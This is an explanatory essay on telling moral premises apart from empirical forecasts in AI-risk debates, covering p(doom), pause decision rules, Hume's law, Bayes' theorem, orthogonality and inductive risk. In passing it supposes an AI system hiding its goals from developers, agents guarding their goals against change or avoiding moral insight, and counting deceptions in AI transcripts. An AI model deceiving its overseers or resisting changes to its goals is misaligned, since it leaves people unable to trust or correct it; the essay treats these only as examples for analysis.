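# Separating moral premises from empirical forecasts in AI risk positions

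## What in a position on AI risk is a moral premise, and what is a forecast?

Some people want governments to pause or ban the development of more capable AI systems, others want development to go faster, and many want something in between. Each of these positions combines forecasts with moral premises. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, or how likely it is, that events could in principle show to be accurate or not. A moral premise is a claim about what is good, bad, required or acceptable. For example, "AI systems will outperform human researchers before 2035" is a forecast, while "It is wrong to gamble with the lives of people who have not agreed to the gamble" is a moral premise that no event will confirm or refute.

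Three forecasts are common in positions on AI risk. Timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of capability, such as doing any intellectual task as well as a person can. Forecasts of alignment difficulty concern how hard it will be to build powerful systems whose goals fit with human ones. The third forecast is the probability of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or, on wider and disputed definitions, another permanent loss of comparable size. People usually give this forecast as a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability, and informally call it p(doom). *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, cites figures ranging from effectively zero for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, to 99% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

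The values that matter most in these debates also fall into three kinds. The first is longtermism, roughly the view that making the distant future go better should be one of our main moral concerns (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025, *Essays on Longtermism*). The second is risk attitude, or how much extra weight a person gives to bad outcomes, beyond their probability and badness. Two people may agree that a venture has a 1% chance of ruin, agree on how bad ruin would be, and still differ over whether to go ahead. The third is the value a person places on technological progress, on the longer lives, higher incomes and new knowledge it may bring, and therefore on getting these benefits sooner.

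The best-known version of longtermism already contains forecasts. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that impact on the far future, which starts perhaps a hundred years from now, is the most important feature of what people do today. Their "axiological" version is about value: in the most important decisions that people now face, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. Their "deontic" version is about what people ought to do. Both versions depend on how many people will live in the future and on whether anyone can predictably affect them. A reader could share all of Greaves and MacAskill's moral views and still reject strong longtermism, because they believe that the expected effects of all present actions fade out within a century. The moral core is only the claim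 that an event matters just as much whether it happens next year or in ten thousand years.

### An argument with no moral premise

Some arguments that AI endangers humanity consist of forecasts alone. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, organise their analysis around a short one:

1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
2. If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity.

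The argument's conclusion is that AI systems will destroy humanity, and the three philosophers count near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as destruction too. A person could accept this argument just as readily whether they welcomed or dreaded the end of the species.

Their support for the premises is also factual. For the first premise, they point to recent progress, the money and talent going into the field, and the prospect of AI systems that improve AI systems. They add that superintelligence may not be necessary, since millions of human-level systems in charge of weapons and large parts of the economy could be dangerous enough. For the second premise, they argue that powerful AI systems would probably conflict with people over resources and human plans to control AI. Safety measures would then have to work almost perfectly for thousands of years, because small risks accumulate.

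Humanity survives if either premise fails, and Cappelen and colleagues describe four ways that could happen. Scientific barriers might keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If extremely powerful systems do arrive, their goals might keep them from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. The possibility of a ban shows that forecasts can be about moral opinions. A ban depends on enough people thinking it right or prudent, but a prediction that they will is still a forecast, and the forecaster need not agree with them.

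To estimate p(doom), Cappelen and colleagues multiply together the chances that each of the four protections fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. A forecaster who gives each protection a 50% chance of working gets 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. One who gives each a 10% chance gets 0.9⁴, or about 66%, and one who gives each a 90% chance gets 0.1⁴, or 0.01%. The highest estimate is 6,561 times the lowest, yet the forecasters could agree on every moral question. A wide spread in p(doom) therefore doesn't by itself show that forecasters hold different values, since moderate differences over a few factual steps can produce it.

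Cappelen and colleagues implicitly make a value judgment when they describe a chance of at least 5% as "significant". The 5% is a forecast, but whether it is significant depends on what is at stake. Most people would accept a 5% chance of rain at a picnic, but not a 5% chance of their plane crashing.

### From a forecast to a recommendation

A person who accepts both premises needs several more to conclude that anyone ought to act. They need to believe that the destruction of humanity would be bad, and have some idea of how bad. They also need to forecast that some available action would make it less likely, and have a view of that action's downsides. Finally, they need a principle about when the balance of good and bad makes an action a duty, since many people think that doing the best thing is sometimes optional.

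Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, lay out most of these steps separately. They begin with a forecast. If humanity has a 0.1% chance of lasting another billion years, with ten billion people in each century, the expected number of future people is at least 100 trillion. They add the moral claim that timing does not affect importance. To get from "best" to "required", they add the premise that people are morally required to take an action when its effects are much better than those of the alternatives and the extra personal sacrifice is comparatively small. On their account, a passerby must wade into a pond to save a drowning child, but not to fetch a child's football.

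They also concede that the case for reducing extinction risk "hangs on our moral view". Some philosophers hold a person-affecting view, on which it matters that existing people have good lives but not that more people with good lives come to exist. Someone who holds this view can accept every forecast in the argument and still think the absence of trillions of future people is no great loss.

### A pause: one rule, two people

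A simple decision rule puts these ingredients together. Support a pause in AI development if

p × L × e > C

Here p is the probability of catastrophe without a pause, L is how bad the loss would be, e is the share of the risk the pause would remove, and C is how bad the pause itself would be, in the same units as L. The left side is the harm a pause would avert on average.

In an example with invented numbers, two people, A and B, agree that a pause would remove a quarter of the risk and have downsides totaling 3 units.

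| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| p, probability of catastrophe | 2% | 20% |
| L, badness of the loss | 1,000 | 50 |
| e, share of the risk removed | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| C, cost of the pause | 3 | 3 |
| p × L × e | 5 | 2.5 |
| Verdict on the pause | supports | opposes |

Person A wants to pause AI development and person B does not, even though B thinks catastrophe is ten times as likely as A does. A might be a longtermist who counts the loss of all future generations, while B might count mainly the people alive now.

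Both p and e are forecasts, while L and C combine forecasts with moral judgments. L is mostly moral, but it depends partly on a prediction of how many people would otherwise have lived. For C, economists can try to estimate how much growth or medical progress a pause would delay, but a person still has to decide how much that delay matters. The definition of p also needs care, because a forecaster who expects governments to impose a pause anyway may quote a low overall p(doom) while believing that unrestrained development would be very dangerous. Cappelen and colleagues similarly suggest that the probability of doom given a particular strategy may be more relevant to choosing a strategy than the overall probability.

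The rule also has no separate term for risk attitude, so a cautious person might give the left side extra weight. Someone who thinks it wrong to impose any chance of extinction on people without their consent would not use the rule at all.

Real arguments often rely on a small probability of a very large loss. Greaves and MacAskill assume a chance of at least 0.1% of an AI catastrophe over the coming century, which they call highly conservative, and estimate that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would avert at least 1% of that risk. With their main estimate of 10²⁴ expected future beings, every $100 spent does as much good as saving a trillion lives. With their most restricted estimate, 10¹⁴, the figure is 100 lives, compared with 0.025 lives for $100 spent on malaria nets. A small probability is enough for their conclusion because the expected number of future lives is so large.

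*Pausing AI is Positive Expected Value* argues for a pause along the same lines. It grants optimists a 50% chance that superintelligence within a decade would go well, though the author's own estimate is much lower, and urges anyone with a p(doom) of 5% or more to do the calculation. But 5% is not a neutral threshold, since B would not support the pause at 5%, or even at 20%. A remark in the discussion of the post concedes that someone who considers the outcome in question good could use the same formula to favour rushing towards AI.

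### The same forecast with different values

Economic models let us change a value judgment while holding the forecast fixed. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), AI raises economic growth to 10% a year and brings a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use, a risk figure Jones made up for illustration. He then varies γ, which sets how quickly extra consumption loses its worth as people get richer. With γ at 1, the best choice is to run the AI for 40 years, accepting a total extinction risk of about one in three to make the survivors 55 times richer. With γ at 2, the best choice is to stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4% and a 57% gain in consumption. (Economists call γ a coefficient of risk aversion, but it changes how good the outcomes are, whereas risk attitude in the stricter sense is a further weight on top of that.) The forecast matters too, since at a yearly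 risk of 2% the best choice is not to use the AI at all, for every value of γ that Jones tabulates.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has written on existential risk for more than two decades, has used different moral standards in different papers and reached nearly opposite advice. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes the person-affecting standpoint and counts only the interests of existing people. He supposes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, because medicine could hold death rates at those of healthy 20-year-olds. If an immediate launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it still raises their life expectancy whenever

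(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. In 2003 he had looked at the matter from an impersonal standpoint, on which possible future generations count as well, and found that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower existential risk.

The two results can rest on the same forecast of how AI will behave. The 97% is the highest tolerable risk, not a forecast, so Bostrom could propose it while thinking the actual risk was 1% or 90%. It does depend on a forecast about medicine, because if superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the same inequality would lower the tolerable risk to one third.

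Readers can easily mistake such a conclusion for its author's whole view. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström describes Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for AI accelerationism, a position Häggström finds abhorrent in present circumstances. But Bostrom wrote in the online discussion of the paper that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, or that it is the one he would endorse all things considered.

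### What a verdict leaves out

Someone who knows only that a person wants to pause or accelerate AI cannot infer that person's forecast. The rule for the pause rearranges to p > C / (L × e), so support for a pause shows that the supporter's p is above a threshold that depends on the supporter's values. The threshold is 1.2% for A and 24% for B. Similarly, many leading AI researchers signed a public statement in May 2023 that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". This is a claim about what ought to be done, and people with a p(doom) of 1% and people with a p(doom) of 90% could both sign it sincerely.

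Evidence can therefore settle only part of the dispute. Suppose A and B study the same research and both arrive at 10%. The left side of the rule is now 25 for A and 1.25 for B, so they agree about the risk but still disagree about the pause. Any shared forecast between 1.2% and 24% leaves them on opposite sides. Evidence about e, or about the factual parts of L and C, could bring them closer, but any disagreement left after that is moral, and more forecasting will not remove it. A could also easily mistake B's opposition to the pause for a belief that AI is safe, and then spend the argument on capabilities and alignment, where B is already more worried than A.

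Now suppose that A reads some moral philosophy and, without learning anything new about AI, comes to think that L is 50 rather than 1,000. The left side of A's sum falls from 5 to 0.25, and A stops supporting the pause. This is reasonable, because values are supposed to affect decisions. If A runs an AI company, the change may also affect what the company does, and an outsider's forecast should take that into account, much as the total risk in Jones's model depends on how long people choose to run the AI. It is harder to say whether a change in values alone should ever change p, A's 2% credence that development without a pause would end in catastrophe.

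## Can a value judgment count as evidence about what AI will do?

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (book 3, part 1, section 1), David Hume complained that moral writers begin with claims about what is true of God or human affairs, then move without warning to claims about what ought to be. He thought they owed their readers an explanation, because "ought" expresses something new and he could not see how anyone could deduce it from premises that lack it. Hume's law is now the name for the thesis that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is". This is why the forecast that AI will destroy humanity does not, on its own, entail that governments ought to restrict it.

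Hume's law is narrower than it may seem. Pigden, in *On the Triviality of Hume's Law*, reads the passage as the logical point that a valid argument cannot yield content its premises lack. On this reading, Hume could accept that facts bear on morals. He defined virtue as any quality that gives a spectator a pleasing feeling of approval, and then proposed to find out by observation which qualities do so.

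Even the narrow version needs repair, as the New Zealand logician Arthur Prior showed in 1960 with this argument:

1. Tea-drinking is common in England.
2. Therefore, either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

The argument is valid, because "P or Q" follows from P whatever Q is. If the conclusion is a moral claim, Prior has derived an "ought" from an "is". If it isn't, he can combine it with another non-moral premise, that tea-drinking is *not* common in England. Together they imply that all New Zealanders ought to be shot, which is certainly a moral claim.

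The usual reply is that the "ought" in Prior's conclusion is irrelevant to the argument's validity. As Pigden points out, the argument would be just as valid if the second half of its conclusion said that all New Zealanders are hedgehogs, or that people ought *not* to shoot them. Pigden therefore amends the law to say that "ought" cannot appear in the conclusion of a valid argument without appearing in the premises, unless replacing it with anything else would keep the argument valid. His proof requires treating "ought" as ordinary vocabulary, like "hedgehog", and not as a logical word, like "or". Russell, in *How to Prove Hume's Law*, instead proves a version of the law from a general theorem about several barriers to inference, of which the is-ought gap is one. But Magnus and Mandle (2014), in *What kind of is-ought gap is there*, argue that people can codify their rules of inference with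 or without the gap, so there is no categorical answer to whether it exists.

One barrier in Russell's later book, *Barriers to Entailment*, is that statements purely about the past never entail a substantive statement about the future. Nobody concludes from this that claims about the future are neither true nor false. In a review of the book, Pigden (2025) uses the parallel to argue that Hume's law doesn't support that conclusion about value claims either.

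Every AI forecast is an inference from the past to the future, and past events can make a forecast probable without entailing it. Because evidence does not require entailment, Hume's law cannot settle whether a value judgment is evidence for a forecast. The law also concerns inferences from "is" to "ought", whereas someone who bases a forecast on values reasons from "ought" to "is".

### From "ought" to "is"

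The moralistic fallacy is inferring that something is true because it would be good, or false because it would be bad. The Harvard scientist Bernard Davis used the phrase as the title of a 1978 article in *Nature* about whether moral objections should block scientific inquiry. In debates about AI, an optimist commits the fallacy by reasoning that extinction would be so terrible that researchers will surely prevent it. A pessimist makes the opposite mistake by reasoning that something so terrible must be likely. The pessimist's mistake is easier to miss, because people call a risk "serious" when the harm is probable, when it would be very bad, or both.

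Barber (2013), in *Science's Immunity to Moral Refutation*, gives the example of research suggesting that fish feel severe pain. The research may be a reason to doubt that eating fish is permissible, but a person's conviction that it is permissible is no evidence against the research. The conviction may still reasonably prompt them to check the methods more carefully.

It is hard to explain why a value judgment shouldn't count as evidence about what AI will do. Many philosophers think that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. If they are right, "AI companies ought to make superintelligence safe before they release it" entails that the companies can do so. The premise sounds reasonable, but nobody should conclude from it that the alignment problem can be solved.

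Basl and Coons (2017), in *Ought to Is*, illustrate the error with a man who has overslept. He hears his hungry children and judges that he should get out of bed. He also knows that he should stay put if there is a weight-sensitive bomb under the mattress. From these two claims he deduces that there is no bomb. The deduction is valid, but his judgment that he should get up depended on what he believed about his circumstances. If he had already ruled out a bomb, he has assumed his conclusion. Otherwise, he was entitled only to the judgment that he should get up *unless* there is a bomb. The claim about AI companies has the same defect. It either assumes that they can make superintelligence safe or should read "ought to, if they can".

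Basl and Coons rely on a principle they call mediated access. When a moral judgment depends on a fact, the grounds for the judgment support the fact only if they would have supported it anyway. They do not prove the principle, but they think the absurdity of the bomb case shows that people already accept it.

Some moral principles do not depend on particular facts. A single principle of this kind has no implications for what the world is like, but two together can have some. Adapting an example from Basl and Coons to AI gives:

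1. It is never wrong to do what does the most good overall.
2. It is always wrong to expose people to a risk of extinction without their consent.
3. Therefore, exposing people to a risk of extinction without their consent never does the most good overall.

If both principles hold whatever the facts, we can conclude without any research that the dangers of a risky AI project always outweigh its benefits. That would have to be true even of a project that cured every disease and carried a one-in-a-trillion risk. Such a project is clearly possible, so at least one of the principles is false.

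The same reasoning works with credences. The two principles together entail that such a project is impossible, so someone who gives that claim only 5% credence can't give the principles together more than 5%. Basl and Coons allow that a stubborn reasoner might raise the 5% slightly instead of doubting the principles, but he would still have no grounds for believing the conclusion.

### Why values drop out of Bayes' theorem

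Bayes' theorem is the standard rule for revising a credence in a hypothesis H after learning some evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not-H) × P(not-H)]

P(H) is the prior, the credence in H before learning E. P(E | H) and P(E | not-H) are how likely E would be if H were true and if H were false, respectively. The formula has no term for how good or bad it would be for H to be true.

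Take A and B from the pause example, who differ over how bad a catastrophe would be. Suppose now that both begin with a 10% credence that development without a pause would end in catastrophe. A new experiment then finds that a leading AI system hides its goals from its developers. Both think this result had a 60% chance of appearing if catastrophe lies ahead and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Their new credence is

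0.6 × 0.1 / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 25%

for both of them. The difference in their values returns only when they decide what to do. At 25%, B is just above the 24% threshold for supporting a pause, while A passed the threshold of 1.2% long ago.

The theorem does not determine where priors come from, but A's horror of extinction does not by itself justify a higher prior than B's. Let V be the claim "extinction would be a terrible loss." As evidence, V can raise the credence in H only if V is more likely to be true when catastrophe is coming than when it isn't. Extinction would be just as terrible either way, so the two likelihoods are equal and V leaves A's credence unchanged. A would need a further belief that connects badness with probability, such as the religious belief that a benevolent God would not let humanity perish. That belief is a claim about God and his intentions, and it needs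 its own support.

The theorem does not imply that A and B will agree in practice. They may have read different research or judge the same experiment differently, and people's wishes sometimes influence their estimates. The theorem also does not settle when a claim has enough support to act on. Barber distinguishes the strength of the evidence for a theory from the theory's acceptability, which also depends on practical consequences. A government might act on a weakly supported warning because ignoring a true one would do so much harm. Some philosophers, however, hold that high stakes also affect what people should believe.

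### Other people's values

Values affect what people do, so facts about values can be very good evidence about the future. The chance of a ban on AI research, for example, depends on what voters and politicians care about. Developers' values are also evidence about the systems they build. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes ways to predict the behaviour of a machine far more intelligent than any person. If its designers can give it the goals they choose, someone who knows what they want can predict part of its behaviour before it exists. If engineers create it by copying a human brain, it might inherit that person's motives, although the copying or later enhancements could corrupt them.

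When alignment is difficult, developers' good intentions are weak evidence about how AI will behave. Suppose a forecaster is 90% confident that developers will try to build a system that defers to people. If such attempts succeed half the time, there is a 45% chance that the developers will try and succeed. If they succeed one time in ten, the chance is 9%, even though the developers' values are the same.

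Someone who despises a company's aims can use them to predict its products just as well as its founder can. The founder's own values are relevant to the founder's forecast only as a fact about one more person, and a stranger who knew them could use them the same way.

Other people's moral judgments can also be evidence of facts they know. If a company's safety staff say it would be wrong to release a new system, an outsider has some reason to think the system is dangerous, because the staff have probably studied its test results. The staff learn nothing new about the system from their own judgment. The outsider's inference is consistent with the principle of mediated access. Basl and Coons accept that reliable testimony about what someone ought to do can support a factual conclusion, as long as somebody had independent access to the facts.

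### Forecasts that change the outcome

Some forecasts affect the events they predict. A prediction that a bank will fail can cause the failure by prompting depositors to withdraw their money. Similarly, if a government announces that a rival will build superintelligence within five years and starts a crash programme, the rival may speed up in response. A warning can also prevent the disaster it predicts by persuading people to take precautions.

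A simple model shows what this means for a forecaster. Suppose the probability of an AI catastrophe is 20% if nobody gives a warning, and governments respond to a published forecast q by lowering it to

20% − q/2

If publishing a forecast prompts precautions that lower a 20% risk by half the published figure, a forecast of 20% would be too high, because the risk would fall to 10%. Only a forecast of 13.3% would remain accurate after publication, because 20% minus half of 13.3% is 13.3%.

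Now suppose the forecaster cares above all about preventing catastrophe. Publishing 40% would bring the probability down to zero, so the forecaster has a strong moral reason to publish that figure. But a forecaster who understands the model will not *believe* 40%, because once the warning is out, the right credence is zero, even for an observer who hoped for catastrophe. The forecaster's values affect the world by affecting what the forecaster says. Publishing a forecast of what will happen *if governments take no new precautions* avoids much of the difficulty. In this model that forecast stays at 20%, and it would not be mistaken merely because governments listened and no catastrophe occurred.

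Values are harder to separate from forecasts when more than one forecast would come true if believed. Suppose AI companies will keep a safety agreement if they expect each other to keep it, and break it if they expect each other to break it. A forecast that everyone trusted would be accurate whether it predicted success or failure, so an influential forecaster could choose to predict success because success would be better. This is probably the closest a preference can come to settling a forecast without the forecaster making a mistake. Even here, to be confident in the agreement, the forecaster would need evidence that the companies trust them, and for someone without influence, preferring success would be no reason to expect it.

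### Would a superintelligence discover morality?

Metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether any are true, can also bear on forecasts of alignment. Moral realists believe that some moral claims are objectively true. One could argue from realism to an optimistic forecast as follows:

1. There are objective moral truths.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent would come to understand them.
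3. Any agent that fully understood them would want to act on them, strongly enough to override its other goals.

If all three premises are true, a superintelligent system would end up with good goals even if its designers had given it bad ones. A realist can consistently reject the argument, because moral truths could exist without every intelligent agent discovering or caring about them.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the standard reply. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. For example, a superintelligence might want only to count the grains of sand on a beach. Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire gives the thesis some support, but the thesis does not depend on it. Even if some moral beliefs could motivate by themselves, a very intelligent agent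 might have desires strong enough to override them, or might never form them.

Bostrom can say this partly because he uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will happen on a Tuesday. This man may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning. Bostrom argues that a machine could likewise plan superbly while lacking whatever faculty a full understanding of morality requires.

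*The domain of orthogonality* argues that, if moral truths motivate by themselves, a large share of the combinations of intelligence and goals would be impossible. Much depends on premise 2. If a good enough reasoner can discover moral truths as it might discover a theorem, it would be odd for a machine that surpasses people at all other reasoning to miss them. If understanding them takes something more, such as a capacity for sympathy, greater intelligence may not help. Some defenders of orthogonality do not address this question. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*, for example, sets aside the literature on moral realism, partly because it is contentious.

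Bostrom argues that agents with very different final goals would have reason to protect those goals from change, since an agent that stops wanting something is less likely to bring it about. A machine might therefore avoid moral insight if it foresaw that the insight would change its goals.

The orthogonality thesis concerns which agents are possible, so it does not show that a real AI system is likely to have bad goals. Bostrom himself notes that the thesis does not imply it would be practically easy to give a superintelligence a chosen goal. A forecaster has to combine a credence in the three premises with a forecast for the case in which they fail. Let R stand for all three premises together, and suppose a forecaster thinks a superintelligence has a 90% chance of good goals if R is true and a 50% chance if R is false. With a 20% credence in R, the overall chance of good goals is

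0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 58%

With a 60% credence in R, the forecast is 74%. Philosophical arguments about R can therefore reasonably change a forecast, but wishing that R were true is not a reason to change it, because the wish is no more likely to occur if R is true.

R also makes particular moral claims relevant to forecasts. If a superintelligence would do whatever morality requires, the claim that it is wrong to kill people becomes a reason to expect human survival, although only for someone who accepts R and has good philosophical grounds for the moral claim. But if the true morality favoured replacing humanity with happier beings, R would make human extinction more likely, and even people who found that morality appalling would have to expect it.

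## Should high stakes change what one believes?

Philosophers of science have argued for seventy years over whether scientists can leave the consequences of a mistake out of their reasoning. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that they cannot. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that it is probable enough, and that threshold depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want stronger evidence that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Carl Hempel later called the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

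Statistical tests make the choice between two kinds of error explicit. A researcher who tests for an effect at the 5% level accepts a one-in-twenty chance of finding one if there is none. A stricter level would produce fewer false alarms but miss more real effects, and the data cannot show which mistake is worse.

An AI company faces a similar choice when it declares a new system safe to release. But Rudner's main argument doesn't apply to someone who states a p(doom) of 10%, because they have accepted neither the hypothesis that AI will destroy humanity nor the hypothesis that it won't.

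In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) concluded that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. Suppose tests make it probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That probability might be high enough for a vet to vaccinate monkeys but too low for a doctor to vaccinate children. A scientist who accepts or rejects the hypothesis on behalf of both will make the wrong choice for one of them. If the scientist reports only the probability, the doctor and the vet can each weigh it against the consequences of a mistake in their own case.

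A p(doom) is useful for the same reason. A regulator and a student choosing a career can both start from an estimate of 10% and weigh it against different things. If a forecaster raises it to 20% because extinction would be so terrible, and the regulator then multiplies that figure by the badness of extinction, the regulator will count the badness twice.

### What goes into a probability

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports that a hypothesis has probability p has accepted a second hypothesis, that the probability is p, and that accepting it also requires a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. He seems right about a person's own credence, since someone can be 10% confident of a catastrophe without accepting any further claim about the 10%.

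A published figure depends on many earlier choices. Douglas shows in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* how such choices affected research on dioxin, a toxic pollutant. In a study published in 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin for two years and then examined slides of their livers for tumours. A pathologist re-examined the female rats' slides for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and seven more did so in 1990 at the paper industry's request. The three evaluations produced different tumour counts from the same slides. The seven pathologists could not agree on how to classify the abnormalities, so they voted. Maine then relaxed its water-quality standards based on the 1990 figures.

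A pathologist who counts every doubtful growth as cancer will rarely miss a tumour but may cause needless regulation, while one who counts none may leave the public exposed to a poison. Pathologists can often avoid this problem by classifying growths without knowing which animals received the chemical. Here, however, the livers of rats given the two higher doses were visibly damaged, and most of the doubtful cases came from those rats.

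Similar choices can affect a p(doom) estimate. Suppose researchers read 1,000 transcripts of an AI system at work and find 20 clear deceptions and 30 doubtful cases. They could report a deception rate of 2% or 5%, depending on whether they count the doubtful cases. A forecaster who trusted the published figure would unknowingly adopt the researchers' view of whether overcounting or undercounting deception is worse.

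Even so, the stakes don't have to determine the number. The researchers could publish both counts, or they could estimate that half of the doubtful cases are deceptions and report 3.5%, aiming only for accuracy. Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, objects that scientists often cannot make such estimates. Epidemiologists, for instance, rely on death certificates without knowing how often the certificates are wrong about rare cancers. An estimate of the error can also be mistaken, so somebody has to judge whether it is good enough. Douglas concludes that estimating uncertainty only moves the value judgment to the estimate itself.

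Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* also defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly by considering how they must report their results. For example, if a government form offers only "low", "medium" and "high" risk, an adviser whose estimate falls near a boundary may have to consider whether rating the risk too high or too low would do more harm.

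These arguments show that values can affect a published p(doom) without anyone being careless or dishonest, but they do not show that an outcome is more likely because it is worse. Douglas agrees that values may help decide how much evidence to demand but may never replace it. A forecaster who suspects that a study overstated a risk out of caution should correct for that.

High stakes do give people a reason to investigate further. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe worked out that the chance was tiny. Rudner wanted to know how high a probability of safety the physicists had demanded, and whether they had ever framed the question that way.

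Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, notes that three of the physicists reported that ignition was very unlikely but still called further work "highly desirable". He compares their report with OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. OpenAI judged that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, but added that the risks needed more research. In both cases, the stakes made more research worthwhile but gave no reason to expect that it would raise the risk estimate rather than lower it.

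### A threshold for action

Many actions are all-or-nothing, even when the beliefs behind them are held only to a degree. As Jeffrey remarked, a skater who is unsure about the ice cannot arrange to fall in only part way. Decision-makers therefore need a threshold of credence at which to treat a danger as real. They can derive it by comparing how bad it would be to ignore a real danger with how bad it would be to act on a false one.

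Let p be the probability that the danger is real, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed danger, each compared with the right response. Treating the danger as real costs (1 − p) × F on average, and ignoring it costs p × M. Treating it as real is cheaper when

p > F / (F + M)

Here are two cases in which the probability of danger is 3%:

| | Missed danger much worse | Mistakes equally bad |
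|---|---|---|
| F, cost of a false alarm | 1 | 1 |
| M, cost of a missed danger | 99 | 1 |
| Threshold | 1% | 50% |
| Average cost of treating it as real | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Average cost of ignoring it | 2.97 | 0.03 |
| Verdict | treat as real | ignore |

Both columns have the same credence and differ only in the action. Someone who says "we have to assume that AI is dangerous" may therefore think the danger is quite unlikely.

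The earlier rule for a pause has the same form, with thresholds of 1.2% for A and 24% for B. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls a threshold of this kind a *Faust parameter*, which Häggström explains as the highest risk of extinction a person would accept from continued AI development. Aaronson sets his own at 2%, reasoning that many other things threaten humanity and AI might save it from them. Häggström does not state his own parameter, but says it is far below the current risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages. Listing Aaronson's 2% and Häggström's double-digit figure as two estimates of p(doom) would confuse a limit on acceptable risk with a forecast.

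### Outright belief and knowledge

*Pragmatic encroachment* is the thesis that practical stakes affect whether a belief is justified or counts as knowledge. The best-known example comes from the philosopher Jason Stanley. *Rational Stability under Pragmatic Encroachment* (Schroeder 2017) gives a version in which Hannah and her wife drive past their bank on a Friday, meaning to deposit their pay, but the queue is long. Hannah remembers that the bank was open on a Saturday a few weeks ago, so she says they can come back tomorrow. In one version nothing depends on the deposit, and in the other they may lose their home if the money isn't in the bank by Saturday.

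If Hannah seems justified only in the first version in believing that the bank will be open, the stakes must explain the difference, since her evidence is the same in both. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath reach a similar conclusion from the principle that if you know something, it is rational to act as if it is true. It would be rash for Hannah to act as if the bank will be open when her home is at stake, so in that version she doesn't know that it will be. Similarly, someone who is 97% sure that an AI system will follow its instructions might be justified in believing that it will if the system sorts photographs, but not if it controls a power grid.

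Most defenders of the thesis apply it to outright belief, simply taking something to be true, and not to credences. Schroeder points to Stanley's work as an exception. People who act on credences already take the stakes into account. If Hannah is 90% sure that the bank will be open, she can weigh the 10% chance that it won't be against the loss of her home, and join the queue without lowering her credence.

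Schroeder also argues that someone whose credences changed with the stakes would accept bets that together guarantee a loss. Suppose Hannah's credence that the bank will be open on Saturday is 90% on Friday afternoon and rises to 95% that evening, only because the bank has closed for the day and she no longer has a decision to make. In the afternoon she will pay 10 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the bank is closed on Saturday. In the evening she will pay 95 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it is open. She has spent $1.05 and will get back $1 whether or not the bank is open. A p(doom) that rose at the birth of a child, with no new evidence about AI, would have the same defect. Schroeder acknowledges that some philosophers doubt that losing bets can show what it is rational to believe, but the point about taking the stakes into account does not depend on betting.

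Outright beliefs that change with the stakes are awkward too. Schroeder imagines that Sam is riding a Ferris wheel and is always 98% sure that her seatbelt would hold if she leaned out. At the bottom, where she could fall only four feet, she believes that it would hold, but at the top she doesn't. So whenever she is at the bottom, she expects to give up a belief that she regards as true. Schroeder thinks defenders of encroachment can avoid this result, because it might be irrational for Sam to drop an existing belief merely because she is higher up.

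Quanbeck and Worsnip (2025) propose in *A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment* that the stakes never change what the evidence justifies. In their example, two football fans, Liam and Noel, use the same statistical model and are both 90% sure that Manchester City will beat Norwich City. Liam believes City will win. Noel, who cares more about avoiding errors, suspends judgment. Quanbeck and Worsnip think neither has made a mistake, because evidence that is strong but not conclusive often permits belief without requiring it. Practical considerations can then decide between the permitted options. In both versions of Hannah's case, her evidence may permit her to believe that the bank will be open, but when her home is at stake she ought, all things considered, to suspend judgment.

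Quanbeck and Worsnip also argue that if the threat of losing a home can affect whether a belief is justified, as encroachment holds, it is hard to explain why a million-dollar bribe to believe that AI is harmless cannot. On their own view, the bribe could at most lead someone to a belief that the evidence already permitted.

Whichever view is right, "I believe that AI will not destroy us" is a poor guide to the speaker's forecast. Two people who both put the risk at 10% could reasonably differ over whether to say it, as Liam and Noel differ over the football match.

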